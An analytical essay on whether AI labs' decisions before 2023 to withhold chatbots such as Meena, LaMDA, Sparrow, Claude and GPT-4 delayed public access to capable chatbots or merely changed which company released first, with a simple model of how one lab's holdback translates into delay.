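# Whether AI labs' restraint before 2023 delayed progress or only changed who led

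## What the labs held back, and what would count as a delay

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public. Other companies already had similar programs. Google had been running conversational software internally for years. DeepMind, a British AI company that Google had bought, had described a chatbot in a paper two months earlier. Anthropic, a startup founded by former OpenAI researchers, had trained one that spring. OpenAI itself had a much stronger model than the one it released. All of these companies had chosen, at least for a while, to keep working systems from the public. It is still unclear whether that choice delayed capable chatbots, and slowed later progress as a result, or hardly affected the timing and only changed which company went first.

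The programs in question are language models, which are neural networks that learn from an enormous quantity of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, described two stages in turning such a network into a chatbot. Pre-training produces a "base model" that can imitate more or less any page on the web. The base model is awkward to use because it may respond to a question with more questions. Post-training then narrows its behaviour to that of an assistant that answers.

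ChatGPT's main post-training method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. OpenAI (2022) described the steps in its launch post. Human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate these conversations. Trainers then ranked several replies to the same message. OpenAI used those rankings to build a reward model, a second network that predicts how people would rank a reply, and adjusted the chatbot so that its replies scored well. It repeated this process several times.

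### Six models that stayed inside

A holdback is a decision not to release a working model, or to release it only to a few people. Unilateral restraint is a broader term for any slowing or withholding by one developer without an agreement that others will do the same.

Neither term implies a particular motive. Google executives told a federal antitrust court in 2023 that the company had moved slowly because the technology was dangerous. The Justice Department argued instead that Google was far ahead and withheld its work for fear of losing its search monopoly (Alba and Nylen, 2023). A holdback of a given length keeps the public waiting equally long whatever the motive, but the motive affects how long the holdback is likely to last. A company protecting a profitable product has a strong reason to stop holding back once a rival releases its own, and the department cited how quickly Google released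 AI tools after Microsoft entered the race.

The best-documented cases run from 2019 to 2022. OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), but withheld the full version for fear of malicious use. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) introduced other researchers to Google's Meena, and *LaMDA* (2022) introduced them to its successor. But Google's executives turned down the team's requests to let outsiders use the program, according to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. DeepMind described its chatbot Sparrow in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022). The main record for Claude is Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). The main records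 for GPT-4 are Schulman's recollection and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which describes OpenAI's preparations for the launch.

| Model | Working by | What the lab held back | What the public got | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | February 2019 | The full-size model; a paper and a much smaller version came out at once | The full model, nine months later | OpenAI |
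| Meena (Google) | January 2020 | The chatbot, even in a limited release; Google published the paper | Nothing directly; the project became LaMDA | Adiwardana and colleagues; Fox Business |
| LaMDA (Google) | May 2021 | The chatbot; Google showed two recorded conversations and later published a paper | Limited sign-up access from August 2022; Bard, partly on the same technology, in early 2023 | Fox Business |
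| Claude (Anthropic) | Spring 2022 | Public deployment, in favour of safety research | First deployments by March 2023 | Anthropic |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | August 2022 | The whole model, during months of safety work | Release in March 2023 | Patel; *GPT-4 Technical Report* |
| Sparrow (DeepMind) | September 2022 | The chatbot; DeepMind published the paper | Nothing | *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* |

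The second column gives the date of the earliest firm evidence that each model ran. This is not the lab's ready date, the date it could have released a usable chatbot if it had chosen to. Nobody directly observed the ready date for any model the labs didn't release.

Meena shows how wide the room for argument is. Adiwardana and colleagues scored chatbots on whether their replies made sense and were specific to the conversation. The full version of Meena reached 79%, which was 23 points above the existing chatbots they tested and not far below the 86% they gave for people. On that evidence Google had something close to ready in January 2020. But a high score for sensible small talk is compatible with being of little use, and Schulman's impression from Google's papers was that Meena and LaMDA suited playful applications, in which the program takes on a persona, and would not have helped anyone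 rewrite their code. A Google spokesman likewise told Fox Business that a big gap separates a research prototype from a reliable product. (Google had an interest in that answer, of course. Schulman had led the competing product.)

The same gap appears inside OpenAI. The model underneath ChatGPT finished training in early 2022, and Schulman's team then spent most of the year working on the chat version, which friends and family tried for part of that time. The first post-trained versions of GPT-4 occasionally gave amazing answers and occasionally gave unhinged ones, and Schulman judged them not ready for general use. A model can therefore finish training months before it is ready, and some of what looks like a holdback in the table is ordinary product work.

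Public arrival, the date on which a capable general-purpose chatbot first became open to anyone, is easier to fix. It is usually given as 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. EncycloReader records that Google let people in the United States sign up for early access to its LaMDA app that August, but the app was not open to everyone. The November date is still somewhat debatable, because OpenAI had released another instruction-following model a little earlier, and Schulman told Patel that anyone who put a chat interface on it would have got "decently close" to ChatGPT.

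### What a lab can withhold, and what that can slow

A lab that wants to go slowly can decline to train a model, train it without publishing the methods and results, or publish those without giving access to the model. The labs combined these choices differently. OpenAI published the GPT-2 paper but withheld the model, and Google did much the same with its chatbots. Anthropic withheld more. It trained Claude but kept it from the public, generally did not publish research aimed at raising capabilities, and tried to be careful even about demonstrations.

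Publicity complicates the division, because a lab can publish a result quietly or loudly. *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019) points out that researchers do not run a media campaign for every result, and choose which findings to promote to which audiences. Before launching GPT-4, OpenAI recruited forecasters with good track records, who predicted that a quieter launch would reduce the acceleration of AI development, as would a further six months' delay. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives no figure for either effect and calls the method experimental. It adds that recent launches had shown that a quiet announcement can do little to limit acceleration when the ability is new and easy for people to try.

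"Progress" can mean at least three things. One is public arrival, when the technology reaches the public. Another is frontier progress, which is growth in the ability of the best models anywhere, released or not. The third is investment, the money, people and computing power that go into the field. A decision can delay one of these without affecting the others.

None of the six holdbacks in the table involved a decision not to train a model. Once a lab has trained a model, it has already advanced the frontier as far as that model will, even if it never releases it. If a holdback slowed the frontier, it did so later and indirectly, by changing which models were built next or when someone paid for them.

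A lab that publishes its research but withholds the product directly delays only its own launch. Users wait longer for that lab's product, but rivals read the paper, learn which approach works, and have their own products ready no later than if the lab had launched one too. Investors may stay calmer without a popular product to look at, but only until a rival releases one.

Google before 2023 was close to this case. According to Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*, it had published nearly 500 studies since 2019 when Jeff Dean, its longtime head of AI, told staff in February 2023 to hold off sharing their work. Under the new rule, Google would publish a finding only after using it in its products. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* traces the change partly to a concern that Google's papers had helped OpenAI build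 ChatGPT. That concern doesn't establish how much the papers helped, but Google researchers had developed the transformer, the network design on which GPT-2, ChatGPT and the rest all depend, and everyone else got it because Google published it.

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019, it conceded that the innovations behind the model were core to fundamental AI research, so nobody could control such research without slowing AI as a whole. It also conceded that other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped only that withholding the full version would mean fewer organisations had the model at first and give the field more time to discuss the implications. When OpenAI released the full version nine months later, other developers had already released larger models.

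Releasing a model helps advance the frontier fairly directly, because its users generate data. OpenAI said it was launching ChatGPT to learn about the system's strengths and weaknesses, and Schulman counts repeated rounds of deployment and data collection among the reasons GPT-4 improved after its release. A lab that holds a model back gives up some of this feedback, and its next model may be worse as a result.

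Holding back a release can also let progress build up for later. This unused potential, called overhang, can be idle computing power or abilities that a lab has but hasn't released. GPT-4 had finished training more than three months before ChatGPT opened, so the public went from its first capable chatbot to a far stronger model in about fifteen weeks. If ChatGPT had come out a few months later, GPT-4 would not necessarily have been delayed by as much, or at all. Schulman, discussing more powerful future systems, said he would prefer a steady series of small releases to a lock-down that lets "potential energy" build up.

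### The arithmetic of a delay

For public arrival the logic is simple enough to write down. Give each lab a ready date and a holdback, the number of months it then waits. Its release date is the sum of the two. The public gets a chatbot when the earliest of these dates comes round:

Public arrival = the minimum, over all labs, of (ready date + holdback).

The delay from one lab's holdback is how much earlier the first release by any lab would have come if that lab had released as soon as it was ready and the other labs' release dates had stayed the same. If another lab would have released before this one was ready, the delay is zero. Otherwise, it is the length of the holdback or the gap between the lab's ready date and the next release by another lab, whichever is shorter.

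Suppose, purely for illustration, that three labs are ready in months 0, 3 and 7, and call them A, B and C.

| Who holds back | A releases | B releases | C releases | Public arrival | First to release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 0 | 3 | 7 | Month 0 | A |
| A, for 2 months | 2 | 3 | 7 | Month 2 | A |
| A, for 12 months | 12 | 3 | 7 | Month 3 | B |
| B, for 12 months | 0 | 15 | 7 | Month 0 | A |
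| A and B, for 12 months each | 12 | 15 | 7 | Month 7 | C |
| All three, for 12 months each | 12 | 15 | 19 | Month 12 | A |

Suppose lab A is three months ahead of lab B and holds back alone for a year. B releases first, and chatbots arrive three months late. A's restraint both delays progress and changes who leads, but A waits twelve months to produce a three-month delay. If A held back for only two months, chatbots would arrive two months late and A would still release first.

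That gap is A's lead over B. It is also B's catch-up time, the time B needs to match what A has now. One lab can lead in models while another leads in products. After A's long holdback, B has been selling a chatbot for nine months before A sells anything, though A may well have had the better model all along.

In the rows where more than one lab holds back, the delay is hard to attribute to individual labs. If only B holds back, there is no delay, because A has already released. If only A holds back, the delay is three months, and if both do, it is seven. But if B is going to hold back regardless, A's decision accounts for all seven months, because A would otherwise have released in month 0. The effect of A's restraint is therefore three months or seven, depending on what one assumes about B. Several labs were holding back at once in 2022, so estimates of the delay each one caused need not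 add up to the delay they caused together. If all three labs hold back for a year, arrival is delayed by a year and A still comes first, so the order can change only if at least one lab doesn't hold back.

Real ready dates are uncertain, and *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) provides a formal way to treat them. Commey studies whether withholding a dangerous model delays attackers more than defenders, but the same structure applies here. An actor shut out of the model may still get an adequate substitute by developing it, stealing it, buying access through an intermediary or waiting for a competitor's release. The actor gets access as soon as the fastest of these routes succeeds. Commey gives each route a constant chance of success per unit of time. These rates add, so the average wait is one divided by their sum.

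The same reasoning applies to labs. Suppose four labs would each take twelve months on average to release a chatbot if working alone. With all four at work, the average wait for the first release is three months. If one drops out, the wait becomes four months. A second abstention adds two more months, and a third adds another six, bringing the wait to twelve. When many labs are competing, one lab's restraint causes little delay, only about four days if there are ten equal labs. But restraint can still matter, because each abstention adds more delay when others have already abstained. When Patel asked what OpenAI would do if very powerful AI came early, Schulman answered informally that pausing would probably need some coordination among the larger developers.

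### When a rival hears about the model

All of this assumes that the labs act independently, as does Commey's model, which explicitly rules out shocks that hit several routes at once. But labs poach each other's staff, hear rumours, study demonstrations for clues, and change their plans accordingly.

Some of these reactions affect only the lead. A lab can hold its chatbot back until a competitor launches and then follow within weeks. The public still waits for the competitor, but the cautious lab gives up much less of its position than A did by waiting a fixed year. Other reactions affect the date of arrival. Say that lab A is ready in month 0 and hides its model for a year. Lab B is ready in month 3 but plans to polish its model until month 8. In month 4, B's managers hear a rumour about A's model, panic, and release theirs in month 5. That is five months later than if A had launched at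 once, but three months earlier than if A had never built its model or had kept it perfectly secret. Both comparisons are correct. The first measures the effect of A's decision to withhold the model, and the second measures the effect of its decision to build something that others might hear of.

Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude may have affected the timing of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A Reuters story carried by Inside Retail in 2026 reports that OpenAI officials had considered launching a chat assistant in March 2023, but that rumours of Anthropic's chatbot led the chief executive, Sam Altman, to order one released as fast as possible. ChatGPT followed about two weeks later. If this is right, having a cautious rival led OpenAI to launch about three and a half months before the tentative date, but the public still got a chatbot later than if Anthropic had released Claude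 when it was ready. The account relies on unnamed people recalling events from more than three years earlier. A February 2023 Forbes report, quoted in Willison (2025), gives a different explanation, that OpenAI had shelved the chatbot and revived it in November after its preferred alternatives failed to catch on internally.

In the LessWrong discussion under Anthropic's post of March 2023, one participant gave Anthropic credit for not launching Claude before ChatGPT. Another replied that Claude's abilities had leaked to OpenAI employees, and estimated a 30% chance that ChatGPT owed a good deal to somebody there having seen or heard about a demonstration. The discussion then produced a ranking of what a lab can do, from what speeds up AI development least to what speeds it up most: building nothing, building a model and keeping it completely secret, building one that competitors learn about,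 building one and creating excitement through demonstrations, and building one, promoting it and releasing it to customers.

The ranking is one commenter's judgement, unsupported by data, but it corrects the common practice of counting anything short of release as restraint. If the leak theory is right, Claude belongs with the models that competitors learned about. LaMDA belongs with the models that were demonstrated, because Google's chief executive presented recorded conversations with it at the company's annual conference in May 2021.

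The middle of the ranking is less certain than its ends. Google's demonstration reached a huge audience, but no general-purpose chatbot opened to the public for another eighteen months. A rumour might have more effect than that demonstration if it reaches the one company able to ship in two weeks. The ranking also omits labs that publish their methods but withhold the product, as Google did with Meena. Another participant in the thread observed that how much a leak matters depends on what a rival is missing. If there is an obvious way to do something, the news that somebody has done it may be most of the secret. If success took a clever trick, rivals still have to find it, though hundreds of capable people may start looking once they hear the news.

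## Google's unreleased chatbots

Google kept a working chatbot from the public for longer than any other lab, and its executives have since given several explanations that are not entirely consistent. The papers its researchers published before November 2022 are the best place to start, because the researchers did not know ChatGPT was coming and did not have to explain why Google had not released a chatbot first.

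### What the papers measured

Meena began around 2018 as a side project of Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, Google's video platform. The version that Adiwardana and colleagues described in January 2020 had 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on 40 billion words of public social-media conversation. It scored 79% on a test that averaged the share of replies that made sense and the share that were also specific to the conversation. Measuring specificity is necessary because a trivial program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" scored 70% on making sense.

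Neither question does much to measure usefulness. The fixed part of the test used 1,477 snippets of mostly social chat about hobbies, feelings, likes and dislikes. Adiwardana and colleagues acknowledge that it contained no factual questions, such as "how fast is a cheetah", and no arithmetic, even as simple as one plus one. In the other part, people chatted freely with Meena for 14 to 28 turns. About a third of those conversations with the basic version became repetitive towards the end. In one of the worst, Meena said five times that it would love to go to Japan. A hand-written rule removed most of the repetition.

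LaMDA had 137 billion parameters, about fifty times as many as Meena, and Google trained it on general web pages as well as dialogue. According to the *LaMDA* paper of January 2022, the model generated several candidate replies, discarded those it rated unsafe and ranked the rest for quality. It could then check its draft with a search tool. In one example, when a user asked about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, the model first wrote that she had inspired the painter Miró, whose career was over before her first solo exhibition. After two searches, it replaced the claim with a true one about her training in Japanese flower arrangement.

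The checking often failed. Known sources supported only 73.2% of the replies that made claims about the world. The researchers also tested how helpful LaMDA was in two roles. Judges found 57% of its messages helpful when it played a music recommender and 65% when it played Mount Everest. The paper describes LaMDA as a recipe, not yet the final one, from which Google might eventually make production-ready versions.

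In his interview with Patel, Schulman judged that Google's chatbots suited playful personas better than practical work. He worked for a rival, but Google's own researchers chose tests that support his view. They tested usefulness by having a chatbot play a talking mountain, so Google was probably not about to release an office assistant.

In the paper, however, the same model's messages were helpful only 18% of the time as Everest and 31% as the recommender without the extra training. The examples that produced the improvement amounted to less than 0.001% of the pre-training data. So Google had a method for making a language model more useful with little additional data, but it seems not to have decided to apply that method to practical tasks.

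DeepMind came closer with Sparrow, in September 2022. Its researchers used RLHF to train a 70-billion-parameter model to answer questions, search Google for evidence and follow 23 rules, such as not giving financial advice. According to *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, people trying to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. When it offered evidence, raters found the answer plausible and supported 78% of the time. In a small check of 100 ordinary conversations, the researchers judged about 80% of its answers true or mostly true, but said anyone looking for mistakes would easily find them. They also wrote that the rules needed to be expanded substantially before real-world use.

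Of the three systems, Sparrow most resembles ChatGPT. It answered questions, and DeepMind had trained it with the same general method. It was still a research system, but Google's parent company, Alphabet, had the method by September 2022.

### The requests that Google refused

Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, joined De Freitas's chatbot project when it became LaMDA. Fox Business reports that the two asked Google to give outside researchers access to the chatbot, tried to get it into the Google Assistant, and later asked for a public demo. Executives repeatedly turned them down. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager on the project, said that Google's leaders had earlier rejected even a limited release of Meena because it did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness. Google had adopted those principles in 2018, when its employees were protesting against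 a Pentagon drone contract.

The proposal for Google Assistant was the most ambitious of these. More than 500 million people used the Assistant each month, mainly for things like checking the weather and managing appointments. Its team experimented with using LaMDA to answer questions, but executives stopped short of a public demo.

Google may have come close to releasing a chatbot in May 2022. Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google fired that year after he published his conversations with LaMDA and called it sentient, says the company considered launching a version at its annual conference. By his account, it dropped the plan when his conclusions began to cause controversy inside the company. Lemoine is not a neutral source on how much he influenced the decision. If he is right, some of the delay had little to do with how well the program worked.

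At that conference, Google presented AI Test Kitchen, the app that later let some members of the public sign up to try LaMDA. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said on the podcast Cheeky Pint in April 2026 that Google had deliberately constrained the app because it had no complete version of LaMDA trained with RLHF. He said the version he saw was "a lot more toxic" and Google "couldn't have possibly put it out at that time".

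DeepMind's Sparrow weakens this excuse but does not refute it. If RLHF was what was missing, another part of the same company was already using it. But Pichai was talking about LaMDA in the spring of 2022, and DeepMind, then separate from Google's main AI group, published its Sparrow paper in September.

DeepMind may have had an even earlier chatbot, called LMChat. Thibault Sottiaux, a former DeepMind engineer who now leads work on OpenAI's coding tool Codex, described it on the social network X in August 2026. Jay (2026), in *赛博义父Tibo爆料：谷歌早一年就做出了ChatGPT，硬是没敢发！*, quotes him calling it, in effect, ChatGPT a year early. Sottiaux said Google was too nervous to release it and DeepMind was not allowed to launch products that might disrupt Google's business. He worked on the team, so he was in a position to know, but he now works for the rival that benefited and was recalling events from about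 five years before. LMChat later took another code name, and it may simply have been an ancestor of Sparrow.

### Why Google waited

Only some of the explanations for why Google didn't release its chatbot sooner involve restraint. Fairness rules, fear of embarrassment and the wish to protect search revenue are reasons to hold back a chatbot that already works. But if the chatbot was too poor to release, or if Google had spent too little on computing power to build a good one, then it was ready later than people suppose.

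In a talk recorded in Stanford eCorner's *Sergey Brin (Google & Alphabet)* (2025), Google co-founder Sergey Brin said the company had "messed up" by not taking the transformer seriously enough after publishing it and by not investing in more computing power. He also said Google was "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things".

By January 2022, Google had a large model, LaMDA, that showed little sign of underinvestment. It had 137 billion parameters, not many fewer than the 175 billion in OpenAI's GPT-3, and Google trained it on 1,024 of its own AI chips for nearly 58 days. Brin may well be right, though, that Google lost time in the years just after 2017.

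Google's technical leaders seem to prefer quality as the explanation for not releasing the chatbot. Jeff Dean, the former head of its AI research, said that the internal chatbot got things wrong from a search perspective and had some safety issues, according to Hindustan Times' *Google built ChatGPT-style chatbot before OpenAI, didn't release it because* (2026). IT之家's *谷歌曾比ChatGPT早一年做出AI聊天机器人？* (2026) attributes to him the remark that Google did not think the chatbot was better than Google Search. Pichai likewise spoke of a "search quality bias" that gave Google a higher bar.

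This is believable, but search is an odd standard for a chatbot. ChatGPT also made things up, and it appealed to people partly because it did things a search engine doesn't, such as writing and helping with code. A company that judges a chatbot as a search engine will find it lacking, however good it is at everything else. Pichai nearly conceded this on the podcast when he said that Google may have missed a signal from coding, where improvement between models was easier to see.

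Google refused to give even a few outside researchers access to LaMDA, though doing so would have cost it almost no search revenue and would not have required a polished product. That leaves the fairness rules and the fear of embarrassment as motives, and Google had plenty of reasons for that fear. Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users goaded it into supporting Hitler. In late 2020 Google had a public dispute with Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher who said it had fired her over a paper on the risks of programs like LaMDA. (Google denied firing her.) The Lemoine controversy followed. According to Fox Business' sources, these episodes left executives worried about the company's reputation and about search advertising, which supplied most of Alphabet's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022.

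Google executives made the reputational argument to staff at a meeting in December 2022. City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round* reports that Pichai repeated it at a conference in October 2025, saying Google faced a greater "reputational risk" than OpenAI did.

Reputation also explains why Google stopped waiting. ChatGPT's release didn't make LaMDA any safer, so it should have changed nothing if Google had been waiting only for a safe program. But releasing a flawed chatbot is much less embarrassing once a rival has released one and the public likes it. Pichai said as much at the October conference. In NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*, he recalls being excited by ChatGPT because he "knew the window had shifted".

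The search-revenue explanation, which the Justice Department argued in court, accounts for the sudden change equally well. If DeepMind was under the general ban that Sottiaux describes, that would be the strongest evidence for this motive. But the revenue motive doesn't explain why outside researchers couldn't examine the chatbots. Most likely, reputation and revenue both mattered, and the safety rules gave executives a respectable and probably sincere reason to say no.

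Google's conduct was therefore unilateral restraint that would last only until a rival moved. In the podcast transcript, Pichai also says "We were figuring out how to get it out", and that the importance of chatbots had not been fully obvious at the time. Press coverage has sometimes made the restraint sound firmer. The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026) presents the podcast as the story of a company that chose to put safety before speed.

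### Whether ChatGPT hurried Google

Google moved quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The *New York Times* reported that management declared a "code red" and that Pichai moved teams onto AI work. On 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT's launch and the day before a Microsoft event, Google announced a chatbot, Bard, based partly on LaMDA technology. It opened Bard to the public in March.

Google had lowered its standard for releasing a chatbot. It told Fox Business that it often reassesses the conditions for releasing a product, and that it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect, because there was so much excitement about chatbots. The February preview contained factual errors. Fortune (2023) reported that by early April Google had replaced LaMDA with a larger model, PaLM, and that a campaign group had found Bard easy to trick into producing misinformation. Bard's product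 lead was meanwhile reminding people that "Bard is not Search", which was true but would have been an equally good reason to release LaMDA earlier.

Pichai has given two estimates of how much earlier Google launched its chatbot than it otherwise would have. In October 2025 he said that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched it "maybe a few months down the line". Six months later, on the podcast, he said Google would probably have shipped it "nine months later or something like that".

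If "a few months" means three or four, Google would have launched in about March 2023 anyway, and ChatGPT did not change the date. A launch nine months after ChatGPT would have come at the end of August, which would mean Bard came out five or six months early. The code red is hard to reconcile with the shorter figure, because a company does not usually declare an emergency to meet a date it was going to meet anyway.

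Even nine months may be too optimistic. Elizabeth Reid, Google's vice president of search, said the company had been running internal demonstrations of search products with generative AI since early 2022, which is some evidence that it was heading towards a launch. But the demonstrations don't establish that Google planned to launch, and by then it had been turning down proposals to release its chatbot for about two years. Robison (2022), in *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai says ‘broken’ Google Voice assistant proves that A.I*, reported that Pichai was still having to explain on stage in September 2022, less than three months before ChatGPT, that LaMDA was not sentient. ChatGPT probably brought Google's launch forward by about half a year, and possibly by much more.

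Pichai can say what he intended and what worried him, although people tend to remember such things favorably. He could not have observed what Google would have done if ChatGPT had never appeared, and both of his figures favor the company by implying that it was nearly ready to release a chatbot. Testimony deserves more weight when it goes against the speaker's interest or when people on opposite sides agree. Brin, who still sits on the board of Google's parent company, says that Google was too scared, and Sottiaux, who works for OpenAI, says that it was too nervous, so fear is about the best-supported motive.

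How long Google kept the public waiting depends on when its chatbot was ready to release. The delays given here run from each possible date to ChatGPT's release, and they assume that an earlier release by Google would not have changed what other labs did.

| If Google was ready in | Because | Longest possible delay to public arrival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2020 | Meena held sensible conversations | 34 months |
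| May 2021 | Pichai presented LaMDA on stage | 18 months |
| Late 2021 | LMChat was ChatGPT a year early, as Sottiaux recalls | About 12 months |
| May 2022 | Google considered releasing LaMDA, as Lemoine recalls | About 6 months |
| After November 2022 | The chatbot was not good enough, as Pichai recalls | None |

The two earliest dates are hard to defend. Nothing suggests that Meena could do much besides chat, and Google showed the May 2021 version of LaMDA only in two recorded conversations, in which it played Pluto and a paper airplane. Pichai's date seems too late. Google opened a flawed chatbot to the public within four months of deciding that it had to, so it could presumably have done something similar earlier in 2022 if it had felt the same urgency. A delay of between a few months and a year is therefore most plausible, though the upper end depends heavily on one engineer's recollection.

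### What got out anyway

Google withheld the chatbots but published much of what it had learned from them. The Meena paper reported a very strong correlation between how well a model predicted text and how sensible and specific people found its conversation. This was encouraging for any lab with a bigger model. The LaMDA paper went further and gave the size of the network, the number of chips, the amount of human labelling and how the safety filter worked.

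OpenAI probably did not need Google's chatbot papers to build ChatGPT, though the transformer was indispensable. Schulman knew the papers, but he traces ChatGPT to OpenAI's own instruction-following models and to WebGPT, an earlier project of his that answered questions with the help of a web browser. People who use such a system want to ask follow-up questions, so his team decided that the next version should be conversational.

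Shazeer and De Freitas also left Google in late 2021 and incorporated Character Technologies that November. Pichai had personally asked them to stay and keep working on LaMDA, but he did not promise to release it. Shazeer later said, "We'd probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup." Their company's chatbot, Character.AI, was open to the public before ChatGPT. So two researchers who already knew how to build such a system needed about a year at most to catch up, even though they had to start a company first.

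Character.AI is also the closest thing to a test of what would have happened if Google had released LaMDA. LaMDA's builders were free to launch whatever they liked there, and they chose personas such as Socrates or a psychologist, which is what Schulman thought their technology was good for. ChatGPT, rather than Character.AI, set off Google's code red. The comparison is imperfect because a new company has less computing power than Google and may choose entertainment for commercial reasons. Still, it suggests that an early LaMDA might have reached the public as an amusing novelty without having the effect ChatGPT did.

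Google spent $2.7 billion in 2024 to get Shazeer back, Jay reports, and made him a co-lead of its Gemini models. He left again in June 2026, this time for OpenAI.

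## Anthropic's unreleased Claude and the timing of ChatGPT

Anthropic had no search advertising to protect, and few people outside the field had heard of it in 2022, so its stated reasons for holding Claude back are easier to believe than Google's. The effect of holding it back is harder to judge, because people at OpenAI seem to have heard about Claude before the public did and to have launched ChatGPT partly in response.

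### What Anthropic had, and when

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3 before leaving at the end of 2020 with several colleagues to found Anthropic. The founding team had led the training of GPT-3, so the company knew from the start how to build a large language model.

Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. The Reuters story carried by Inside Retail puts this in early 2022, and other accounts put it in the summer. The dates may refer to different stages, since pre-training, post-training and safety testing can finish months apart and people may call the result of any of them the first version. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-4 about seven months after finishing its training.

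Amodei gave a more useful figure in early 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, when he said that Anthropic had delayed Claude's release by "roughly six months". Claude came out in mid-March 2023, which implies that Anthropic could have released it around mid-September 2022. Late summer is therefore the best guess for when Claude was ready. Spring is the earliest defensible date, and it assumes the model needed almost no work after training.

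Anthropic published no test of the first Claude at the time, so it is uncertain how good the model was. The best clue is Anthropic's explanation for finally deploying Claude, which was that the gap between it and "the public state of the art" had become smaller. This suggests Anthropic still considered Claude better than anything the public could use in March 2023, more than three months after ChatGPT's release and a few days before GPT-4's. The March 2023 Claude had the benefit of up to a year's further work, so this doesn't establish what the 2022 version could do, but it makes it unlikely that the earlier model was very weak.

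### Why Anthropic waited

Anthropic's first explanation was mostly about research. In March 2023, the company said it had not deployed Claude because of its safety work. It also explained why people worried about AI would train such a model, which is that some safety methods work only on large models. One example is constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a written set of principles. Anthropic could therefore experiment on Claude without releasing it, so the money spent on training it was not wasted.

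Amodei has since put more weight on the danger of a race. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he said Anthropic delayed the release because it was unsure of the model's safety properties and unsure that it wanted to be the company to "kick off a race". By February 2026, when he appeared on Nikhil Kamath's podcast, the race had become the main reason. He said Anthropic worried that a release would start an arms race and leave too little time to build these systems safely (transcript in The Singju Post, 2026).

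Amodei probably did not add the race motive afterwards, even if the emphasis has changed. Anthropic's 2023 statement did not connect that motive to the decision about Claude, but it warned that competitive races could lead companies to deploy untrustworthy systems, and that safety-motivated research must not speed up the deployment of dangerous technology.

Amodei described the situation in 2022 as a "one-time overhang", in which Anthropic and a couple of other companies could see how powerful the models were but the public could not. Anthropic intended only to avoid being the first to release a chatbot, so it waited until another company had released one. NDTV quotes Amodei as saying on the podcast that "probably the world gained a few months" from the delay. He described a much larger loss for Anthropic, saying that it had probably given up the lead in consumer AI.

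He was answering an interviewer who had asked whether Anthropic's displays of humility were just good strategy, and he offered the holdback as an action people could judge the company by. This gave him a reason to make the sacrifice sound large, but his claim about how much the world gained is modest and fits his earlier figure. If Claude could have come out in mid-September, the public waited about two and a half months until ChatGPT arrived. The other three and a half months of the six-month delay held back only Anthropic's own product, since by then anyone could use a chatbot.

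Amodei leaves out any effect of Claude on OpenAI. His "few months" is right only if OpenAI would have launched ChatGPT on 30 November anyway, or if one starts counting when Claude already existed.

### The chatbot OpenAI had shelved

OpenAI could respond quickly because it already had a chatbot, which most of its staff did not think much of.

Schulman told Patel that GPT-3.5, the model underlying ChatGPT, finished training at the beginning of 2022. Kahn (2023) writes in *The inside story of ChatGPT* that OpenAI originally intended the chat interface as a way to improve its language models. Reinforcement learning needs constant feedback, and people's replies in a conversation make it fairly clear whether the last answer was any good. But testers did not take to the chatbot as OpenAI had hoped. According to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, they weren't sure what they were supposed to talk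 to it about.

OpenAI then tried building expert chatbots for particular professions, but it lacked the right training data. The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) describes a similar debate among the team over whether to narrow the program to meetings, writing or coding. Schulman argued for keeping it general.

Signs of demand were weak. OpenAI demonstrated a chatbot at Microsoft's developer conference that year and generated almost no interest. About 50 friends and relatives of the staff had the prototype, and Nick Turley, who led the product, emailed them all daily to ask about it. Liam Fedus, a researcher on the project, recalled that about 10% of them used it every day. Two of these were startup founders who kept it open for 12 to 16 hours at a stretch. The team later saw this as a sign that people would keep using it, but five daily users out of 50 would not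 have persuaded many people in 2022. Brockman told Forbes, in a passage Willison quotes, that "none of us were that enamored by it".

GPT-4 finished training in August. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman recalls that once his staff had become used to it, they no longer thought GPT-3.5 was very good. OpenAI planned to launch a chatbot that ran on GPT-4.

OpenAI also held back a chatbot for much of 2022, though caution had little to do with it. If the friends-and-family version was good enough to release by late summer, OpenAI's lack of interest delayed public access about as long as Anthropic's caution did. Either company could have ended the delay by releasing its own chatbot.

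Other companies might have ended it as well. OpenAI sold access to its models through an API, a service that lets outside developers build them into their own software. Altman has said that the model for ChatGPT was available there for about ten months before OpenAI made ChatGPT, or from about the end of January 2022. He said he expected somebody to build a good chat interface for it, and OpenAI kept telling people to do so, but nobody quite did.

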